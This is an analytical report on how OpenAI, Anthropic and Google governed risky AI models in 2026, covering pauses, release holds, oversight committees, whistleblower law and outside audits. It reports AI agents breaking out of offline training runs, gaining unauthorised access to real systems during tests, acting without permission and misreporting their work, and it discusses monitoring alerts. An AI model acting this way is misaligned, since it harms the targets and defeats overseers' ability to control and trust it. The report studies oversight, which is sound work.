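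OpenAI's August posts contained one rule with a numerical deadline. When monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are "expected to pause the activity" if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule specifies a trigger, the responsible teams, a decision rule and a deadline, which is more than either company's framework specifies for any release.

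On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run that was meant to be offline contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

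Two and a half hours is five times the limit in the rule, but this does not prove a breach, because the 30-minute limit applies only to the most severe alerts and starts when the teams receive one. OpenAI may have classed this alert as less serious, or staff may have contained the agent before they ended the run. Outsiders can still use the published deadline to ask more precise questions than they could have asked about 27 June: how severe the alert was, and when somebody first restricted the agent.

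### Astra

Astra was a new OpenAI model not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI moved quickly when test results suggested that Astra might have reached Critical, the higher of the two capability thresholds in its framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It gave the news first to Axios, which reported it the same day in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

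OpenAI deserves credit for publishing just one day after reaching its conclusion, and for acting on a suspicion when its framework required a halt only for a model that had reached the threshold. But on 7 August it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stronger security controls, and let the rest of development continue. On 18 August it said that some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new requirements, while "a significant number" of other tasks were still waiting.

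On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, for which its framework specified no safeguards. In the same post, it said it believed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Because OpenAI announced both at once, there was no publicly known period in which the required halt applied. The company could fairly reply that it had spent August preparing so that no halt would be necessary. But a less careful company could also avoid a halt by waiting to designate a model until it was ready to sell it, and the two companies would look alike to outsiders.

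The trigger is a problem because, if a model counts as Critical only when staff say so, they can control when the strictest rule begins. Unclear wording had already led outsiders to dispute that year whether OpenAI had followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The company would have less discretion if the rule applied once staff "cannot rule out" that a model is Critical, and set a fixed number of days to settle the question.

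*Path to Astra* gives much more detail about the evidence than about the decision. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model. OpenAI also built tests with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack its surroundings instead of working on its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

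Both results favour release, but OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for either. A reader cannot tell whether 91.5% was well above the pass mark, just above it, or below it with other protections making up the difference. OpenAI has several layers of protection, including filters and monitoring, so the decision does not rest on any single figure, and it matters more how the committee combined them. The post does not give the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and it identifies whoever accepted the remaining risk only as "we".

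By late September, Mint had reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date". Both may be right, since a model can respect explicit restrictions more reliably in one test and overstep more often in another. But an outsider who relied only on OpenAI's figures would have formed too favourable a view of Astra.

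OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). It kept the strongest cyber features for a small group of testers. The Alder example doesn't cover a partial release like this, because it allows only a release or a hold. A strict developer might restrict a model to what it could safely offer, and a lenient one might do the same to get most of the revenue.

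Restrictions can also change after the announcement. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it "ultimately" intended, and planned to adjust them and widen access. Each adjustment is another decision about acceptable risk. Customers may notice that fewer of their tasks stop without warning, but they cannot tell from this whether the safeguards have become more accurate or less strict.

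OpenAI also revealed a new internal checkpoint when it launched Astra. Its safety overview for the model listed a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the steps it had taken. "Blocking" appears to mean that staff cannot use a model that fails the evaluation. This is a useful addition to the 2025 framework, although OpenAI disclosed it only when the model was ready for customers.

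### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its next version, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also quoted Jain as saying that anything to do with safety involves "a trade-off". In this case the trade-off was with persistence, because OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks and it had also become more likely to carry on without permission.

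Of all OpenAI's decisions in 2026, this one comes closest to the hold in the Alder example. The company shelved a product within weeks of its planned launch, on the eve of its developer conference. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted that Anthropic had released a competing model the same day. A company that cared only about keeping up with competitors would have had good reason to launch.

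However, a lenient developer might have held this model too. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, so the safety problem was also a product fault. If lenient developers would hold a model like this in 20% of cases instead of 5%, and strict ones still in 40%, the hold would raise the chance that the developer is strict to 67% instead of 89%.

OpenAI was also under pressure from elsewhere. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Training of its most capable models was already on hold after the incident of 20 September. An outsider therefore cannot credit the whole decision to the company's safety rule, though none of this shows that Jain's explanation was false.

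Jain's account reveals part of that rule, but only after OpenAI had applied it. A model's failures to stay within scope and report honestly can stop its release, and "the bar" is stricter for models that go to users. The level of the bar is still private, as is the identity of whoever made the decision. Jain explained the decision to a newspaper but may not have made it. The hold applied only to the release, and OpenAI intended to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions.

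### Google's alert in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Later that spring, it published a model card, a document that summarises a developer's tests of a model and their results. The card reported that the model had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google said the model had not reached the critical capability level itself. Google was putting a response plan in place, which included testing cyber capabilities more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

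Google reported the kind of early warning that outsiders would otherwise never hear about, and described its planned response specifically enough for someone to check later. A later model card could show how often the tests had taken place and which safeguards had been introduced sooner. But users already had the model when they learned of the warning, and the original model card did not identify who had approved the plan.

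Outsiders can infer almost nothing about how strict Google is from its decision to keep the model available. Google's framework did not require a hold after an alert, so a strict company following it would have acted the same way as a lenient one. The useful evidence would be what Google did in the following months, when the plan should have produced more tests and better safeguards.

Inferring anything from the absence of bad news is also risky. On 18 September 2026, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed this after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. For about four months, the public had no reason to ask what Google's staff had decided about the test.

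### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing. Anthropic described its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The company had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. It had also stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning environments for those models for several weeks. OODA Loop reported that most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained closed pending manual review or updated monitoring tools. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI.

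Anthropic told Axios that it had wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria", which are rules for deciding when a hold can end. A reviewer who had these criteria and the conditions for reopening the high-risk environments could check whether a pause had ended because the work was finished or because the company no longer wanted to wait.

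These pauses were voluntary, since Anthropic had by then dropped its commitment to pause. A voluntary pause is in one way better evidence of strictness, because a lenient company would have no written rule pushing it to pause. But it is a poor guide to what the company will do next time. If Anthropic does not pause after a similar incident next year, it will not have broken a promise, and outsiders may not find out that it considered pausing.

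Like OpenAI, Anthropic revealed the pauses after they had in most respects ended. It also had other reasons to stop, because the incidents were already public and one had become known through a government body. Outsiders would learn most about Anthropic from pauses that followed a worrying result nobody outside the company knew about.

### The six-week delay

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Amodei presented the delay as a way to meet a higher standard before training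 began, with better protection against theft of the model's weights and more work on aligning the model with human values.

He also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and was now moving more than 100 others. These figures make the delay look like more than a gesture, although they too come from the company.

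Amodei argued that six weeks was a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The argument has some force, because a delay that shrinks a company's lead is harder to fake than a statement of concern, and lenient companies have less reason to accept that loss. But a company loses less of its lead by delaying when a competitor has slowed down too, and OpenAI had suspended training of its most capable models in September.

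Anthropic had also raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, days before the announcement. The money made a delay easier to withstand, but the company also had a large new group of shareholders who might dislike one. KTVU reports the date of the announcement but not of the decision, and an investor would want to know whether the company made the decision before or after it sold the shares.

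No test result prompted the delay, so outsiders can infer little from it about how Anthropic would respond to one. It does show that the company was willing to put off training, which the release procedures do not cover. Outsiders also learned of the delay and its planned end date while it was still under way, so if Anthropic resumes training in January, they can ask what has improved since November. According to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, Amodei said the company might extend the delay if the safety work had not produced adequate results, but Anthropic will decide for itself what counts as adequate.

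The announcement also revealed delays that outsiders had not been able to count. Anthropic had postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to test it further and strengthen monitoring, which outsiders would not have learned from the company's launches.

Anthropic also plans to try out a fixed waiting period of 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company has published this number before making the decision, and the number applies to internal use, which outsiders usually see least. But to check that Anthropic had waited, a reviewer would need to know when the model was ready and when staff first used it to develop its successor, and both dates are in the company's own records.

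## Who inside the company can stop or escalate a bad decision?

Suppose the tester who recorded Alder's 14 break-ins believes the launch should wait, and her manager disagrees. To escalate the decision, she would normally take her objection to a safety committee, then to the executives and then to the board. If the board did nothing, she would have to find someone outside the company. At every step, the person who receives the objection can act on it, pass it on or drop it.

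Even a fairly reliable reporting chain loses many objections. There are three handovers between the tester and the board. If each succeeds 80% of the time (an invented figure), the board hears of only about 51% of objections (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). If the company adds a separate route to the board that works half the time, independently of the first, the board hears of about 76%, because it misses an objection only when both routes fail. The gain is smaller if the same obstacle, such as fear of dismissal, blocks both routes.

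More is known about OpenAI's chain than about its rivals', thanks to its framework, its agreements with two states and testimony in a lawsuit.

| Who decides at OpenAI | Who can overrule them | Whom they must tell | How outsiders might learn of a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | The Safety Advisory Group | The group, in a Capabilities Report | A member of staff speaks out |
| Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive; staff who ask for a summary | OpenAI's published reasoning, if it mentions the dispute |
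| Chief executive | The board, or the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | The committee, though the details are not public | Court testimony or a leak |
| Safety and Security Committee | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Court testimony, or OpenAI's annual mission report if it covers the matter |

### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks, which is part of the first step in escalating a bad decision. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and moved responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, and a spokesperson told Constantin that the research leaders for each risk area all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

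In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, so much of the dispute is about what counts as a team. Whether anyone below Jain compares results across risk areas matters more for escalation. If nobody does, she may be the only person who can notice that several moderately worrying results add up to a serious one, and the whole escalation chain then depends on her judgement.

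*OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, lists the preparedness team among four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved. The page presents this disputed claim as settled, and it dates the team's end to just before the Hugging Face break-in, while the Financial Times dates it to some weeks after. The team's leadership did change in July 2024, when OpenAI moved its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

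### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024), so he helped supervise his own decisions. That September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

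The committee's current powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group, which builds the models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, has assessed how well OpenAI is meeting those conditions.

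Several of the conditions would apply to a model like Alder. When the for-profit company's directors decide a safety or security matter, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release. Its chair may not sit on the for-profit board but can observe the board's meetings.

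OpenAI's framework predates these powers and does not mention them. Someone who read only the framework would think the chief executive made the final decision unless the full board intervened.

The agreements also give the committee a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so it is unclear whether every release needs the committee's consent or can go ahead unless the committee objects. In the second case, executives could launch a model with a known problem by not telling the committee about it.

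The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", that it had delayed others by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

This testimony shows the committee does more than receive reports. His mention of a "final review" suggests that it examines at least some models before release. But as Not For Private Gain points out, outsiders do not know when or why it asked for the delays. Kolter has been chair since 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the agreements. The number of reviews also matters, since two formal delays in five reviews would suggest a much more demanding committee than two in fifty. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked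 only for delays they could easily accept.

The power to halt releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during a test. The committee also oversees development, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI did say the committee would oversee the investigation that followed. TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and that OpenAI did not answer a question about his views.

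### Overlapping boards and missing staff

In early September 2026, nine of the ten directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sat on the for-profit board. Not For Private Gain, a coalition, counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The coalition doubts that directors in this position can supervise the company independently.

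OpenAI could answer that both boards must put the mission first on safety matters, so a director who sits on both has no conflict there. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on which matters count as safety. A director might treat a six-week launch delay as a safety decision or as an ordinary business decision, and the for-profit board must ignore shareholders' profits only if it is a safety decision. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety or security matter, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions this protection covers.

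On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to the nonprofit board and to the committee that can halt a release. He is only a non-voting observer on the for-profit board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit board. *OpenAI Report Card* objected that OpenAI had done the minimum, since only two of 11 directors now meet that description. That is correct, but the appointment may matter more than the ratio suggests because of Christiano's seat on the committee.

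Christiano is also unlikely to be complacent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge the committee this way because it does not publish its decisions.

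The coalition also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It may have some that it has not announced, and the agreements require the company to provide staff and resources free of charge. But an employee lent by the company might hesitate to tell the committee that her own managers were wrong. When Taylor was asked in the Musk case whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the for-profit company "ensures safety". His answer suggests that the nonprofit depends on the company for technical expertise, but it does not prove that the committee lacks help, because the question was only about research.

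Part-time directors without their own staff would struggle to check a claim such as "Alder is still below the capability threshold". They could ask for more data, as Kolter said they had done, but the people whose work they were checking would choose what to send.

The agreements also require OpenAI to report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission, and it could use that report to answer several of these questions. It had published no such report by September 2026, and the first was due soon after the restructuring's anniversary in late October. The coalition asked OpenAI to include when the committee had used its powers, how it learned of incidents and what resources it had. The number of models the committee reviewed, delayed and approved would be especially useful, and would reveal little to competitors.

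### The attorneys general as a last resort

The agreements also require OpenAI's leaders to meet the attorneys general regularly, and they let California's attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. The agreements do not require similar notice when the committee and the chief executive disagree about a release.

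California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and named the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the company. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. He also says the company told his office it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

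No court has ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI developer had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But if Bonta is right about the subpoenas, even an official who negotiated conditions with OpenAI and can demand its records has struggled to learn what happened inside the company, and a customer or investor would have much less chance of finding out.

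### Anthropic's trust and Google's councils

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power over a release than OpenAI's committee. Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the trust described trustees with no financial stake in the company who would elect some of its directors and eventually a majority. The directors could vote on a release that came before the board, but the announcement gave the trustees no veto.

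Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether a model could go ahead, and informed the board and the trust. The trustees would therefore have heard about a disputed release, but they could only try to persuade the directors or replace them. Replacing directors can strongly influence the company over several years, but it is a weak way to stop a launch that is a month away. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the duty to inform the trust may have changed.

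The 2023 design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and an investor relying on the trust would need to know who now holds those votes.

Google's internal councils are harder to place in the chain. An earlier Google DeepMind framework named three: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. Google DeepMind has said that Shane Legg, one of its founders, leads the first and that Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, co-chairs the second. An objection that one of these councils raised with executives might therefore reach some of the same people twice. The councils may have a role in approving response plans, but that is not the same as a power to block a release. The framework also did not name a committee of the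 board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to which a dissenting council member could appeal.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors can give a board information that has not passed through the managers responsible for a launch. They are employees or contractors who check whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board. Large banks and listed companies have long used them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI developers could do the same.

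Gomez and colleagues divide possible audits into three levels. Auditors could examine the model itself, for instance whether a test of its dangerous capabilities reflects what it can do. They could examine the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring. Or they could examine governance, including safety committees, release decisions, escalation and the controls on overriding a decision. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive. The findings of these audits also stay valid longest, because reporting lines change less often than models.

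At Alder's developer, a governance auditor would start by tracing what happened to the score of 14. She would check when the safety committee received it, whether the committee saw the tester's objection and whether anyone overruled the committee's advice. She could do most of this without understanding how the simulated attacks worked. But if the launch team had persuaded everyone that the test was faulty, she would need a specialist to judge whether it was.

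Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but they depend on the company for their pay and careers. An outside firm is more independent, though it also wants the company to hire it again. Schuett (2024), which they cite, warned that real independence would be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

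Reporting to the board helps only if the board is independent. OpenAI's agreements require an audit and risk committee made up only of independent directors, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee exists or of who sits on it.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three launches could pass before an annual audit found a fault in the procedure. They suggest more frequent or continuous checks where risks change quickly. Even then, an auditor would not normally have the power to stop a launch, and would report to the board rather than the public. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing internal or external checks on AI developers cover governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

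### What California's whistleblower law covers

An employee who cannot get a bad decision changed inside the company can report it to the authorities. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter saying that AI workers who did so had too little protection. According to NBC Los Angeles, the employees did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough for effective oversight.

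California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague also covered by the law who has the power to investigate or correct the problem.

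Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to whoever made a report and pass reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. This creates a second route to the board, like the one in the example above. But the tester has a month before Alder's launch, so a quarterly report could arrive too late.

The law leaves out many people and situations. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the tester would qualify, but a sales engineer who overheard that the chief executive had ignored her probably would not. These provisions also don't cover contractors. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, and a good-faith dispute about whether 14 break-ins imply that much harm may not easily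 fit this definition. Other California laws protect employees more broadly when they report illegal conduct, but releasing a risky model may be legal.

The tester has a stronger case if she can show that the company broke its published framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks it makes them publish. A breach is easier to show when the rule is precise. If Alder's developer had promised a committee decision within ten working days, she could report that no committee met, but if the promise was only to keep risk "acceptable", she would have to prove that the company's judgement was wrong.

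OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy, assigns key safety judgements to the Safety Advisory Group. According to Not For Private Gain, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, leaves out that assignment. If that reading is right, an executive who bypassed the group might break the voluntary policy without breaking the legally enforceable framework.

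SB 53's list of recipients also omits journalists and private evaluators such as METR. An employee who takes a concern to either cannot rely on these provisions, even if the evaluator is working with the company.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals.

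OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

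Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside assessors. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied sharing any. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

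These accounts are partly compatible. An employee can have permission to speak to an evaluator and still pass on something he should have kept private. OpenAI may also have enforced a real rule more strictly against people who had irritated management. Anyone deciding between these possibilities would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy said and how OpenAI had treated similar cases, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

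Privacy is a fair reason for the company not to argue about former employees in public, but it does not explain why, if Korbak's account is accurate, the company withheld written reasons from the employees themselves. OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what information was involved. Staff who see colleagues leave on such grounds, without learning what those colleagues did wrong, may avoid outside evaluators altogether, even if OpenAI was right in every case.

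Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and METR was one of four assessors in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. All three researchers, however, criticised the access on offer.

On 8 October, after OpenAI had dismissed them, the researchers posted a letter on X urging the company to keep working with outside experts and to protect open discussion of safety. They addressed it to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day, defending the dismissals.

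## How could an outside reviewer check that the procedure was followed?

OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed disagree about what happened, and only OpenAI's records could settle the disagreement. An outsider with access to such records could do either of two jobs, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

### Compliance and adequacy

An outside reviewer can check whether a company followed its own framework (a compliance review) or judge whether following that framework would keep the risk acceptable (an adequacy review).

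The developer of Alder, the invented model that completed 14 of 20 simulated break-ins, could pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review. Suppose its framework forbids release until hired attackers fail to get past the safeguards, and gives a committee ten working days to decide. The developer hires two attackers for one afternoon, and they fail. The committee meets on the eighth day, reads their report and approves the launch. A compliance reviewer would find no fault, but an adequacy reviewer would object that one afternoon of failed attempts is little reassurance when real criminals have months.

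Conversely, if the developer had hired 20 skilled attackers for two weeks but the committee had then met two days late, the developer would have failed the compliance review even though the public would have been safer.

Some commitments are much easier to check for compliance than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months, and to showing the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. A reviewer can check both from the publication dates and the distribution list. Anthropic also promises to tell its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust "promptly" when its executives approve a report, which is harder to check because the policy doesn't define "promptly". And if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will require a "strong argument" that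 catastrophic risk is contained. A compliance reviewer could confirm that someone had written an argument, but judging its strength requires an adequacy review.

### Six choices

Homewood and colleagues published a design for compliance reviews in May 2025, when they could find no practical guidance on conducting one. They cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that some tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. A review might therefore improve a company's behaviour even if no outsider read the result. How much outsiders would learn depends on six choices.

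One question is who should conduct the review. Homewood and colleagues rate the "Big Four" accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) high on everything except knowledge of AI. They rate evaluation organisations such as METR high on knowledge of AI but low on experience of compliance reviews, so they suggest combining the two. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and legal privilege may protect their findings. A developer might welcome that protection, but it could also keep the findings from outsiders.

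The company must also choose which sources the reviewer can use. Homewood and colleagues sort these into four types, which would reveal different things about Alder:

- Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, would show that a safety committee exists and who sits on it.
- Procedural sources, such as process documents and approval emails, would show that the committee received the score of 14 and approved the launch.
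- Operational sources, such as staff interviews and meetings the reviewer attends, would show whether the committee discussed the tester's objection or ignored it.
- Technical sources, such as evaluation results and system logs, would show whether the score was really 14.

The third choice is how to turn the framework into criteria a reviewer can check. She can grade each commitment as written, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. Or the company can break each commitment into controls, which are specific steps that staff either took or did not take. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, a company that wants its safety case to remain accurate after release might have controls such as a quarterly review of the threats and two staff members assigned to monitor the safety case. The reviewer could also grade how mature each process is on a five-point scale, but Homewood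 and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review.

The company can then choose to publish nothing, announce that a review took place, or release a summary or a detailed report. There is a precedent for disclosing very little in nuclear power, where the World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps the results of its reviews confidential, though a plant may disclose that it has had one.

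The fifth choice is what happens if the reviewer finds that the company didn't comply. The company can carry on as before, or delay certain steps, such as a launch, until it complies in key areas or in all of them. Homewood and colleagues would let the company decide which findings it accepts before any delay applies. This protects the company from a reviewer's mistakes, but also lets it avoid a delay by disagreeing. Requiring it to publish its disagreements would make that harder to abuse.

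A company that chooses when reviews take place may pick a date when its records look good. A fixed schedule prevents this, though staff may be more careful as the date approaches. That tendency is useful if a launch or an incident triggers the review, because staff are then most careful when the risk is highest.

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
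|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Sources | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four types |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | A short list of controls | A full set of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result; share a summary privately with customers, industry bodies and government | Publish the summary; share detailed results privately |
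| Consequences | No delay | Delay certain steps until compliant in a few key areas | Delay certain steps until compliant in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues think a leading developer could manage either of the first two packages in its first review. The minimalist one would do little to reassure anyone worried about Alder. An accountant would read the organisation chart and the board minutes, and the developer would announce that a review had taken place, perhaps without giving the result. A reviewer would need the second package to see the committee's approval emails and talk to the tester.

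Even under the comprehensive package, an annual review could come eleven months after Alder's launch. A company could shorten this delay by adding a short review whenever a model reaches an alert threshold. The extra reviews would cost more, but each would cover only one decision.

### Security, cost, false results and silence

Homewood and colleagues identify several obstacles to outside reviews, including security risks. A reviewer may learn how a company protects its models, and she or someone who hacks her could misuse that knowledge. Companies that handle bank or defence secrets already limit this risk by vetting reviewers as they would new staff, recording every file the reviewers open, dividing the work so that nobody sees everything, and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. A developer can also withhold some material, provided the reviewer reports that it did.

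The cost of an outside review includes the reviewer's fee and the time that managers, lawyers and other staff spend on it. A company can reduce the cost by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer, involving lawyers early and doing an internal review first. Some costs are the same however small the review is. These fixed costs are a serious objection for a small developer but a weak one for a company that spends billions on computing power.

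False results are more worrying. A reviewer may pass a company that broke its rules because she missed something or wants the company to hire her again. Homewood and colleagues recommend giving reviewers enough information, using more than one, and avoiding firms that sell the company other services. Developers may find it hard to avoid such firms. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly to evaluate it from the inside, and the two companies already run a joint business group. These ties do not show that Accenture will be lenient, but outsiders can't easily rule it out.

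Outside reviewers may also understand less than the people they review. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) argues that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal processes but not replace them, because internal teams know their own systems well. This is a sound reason to keep internal checks, but a weaker objection to a compliance review, since an outsider can establish whether a committee met without understanding the model as well as its makers do.

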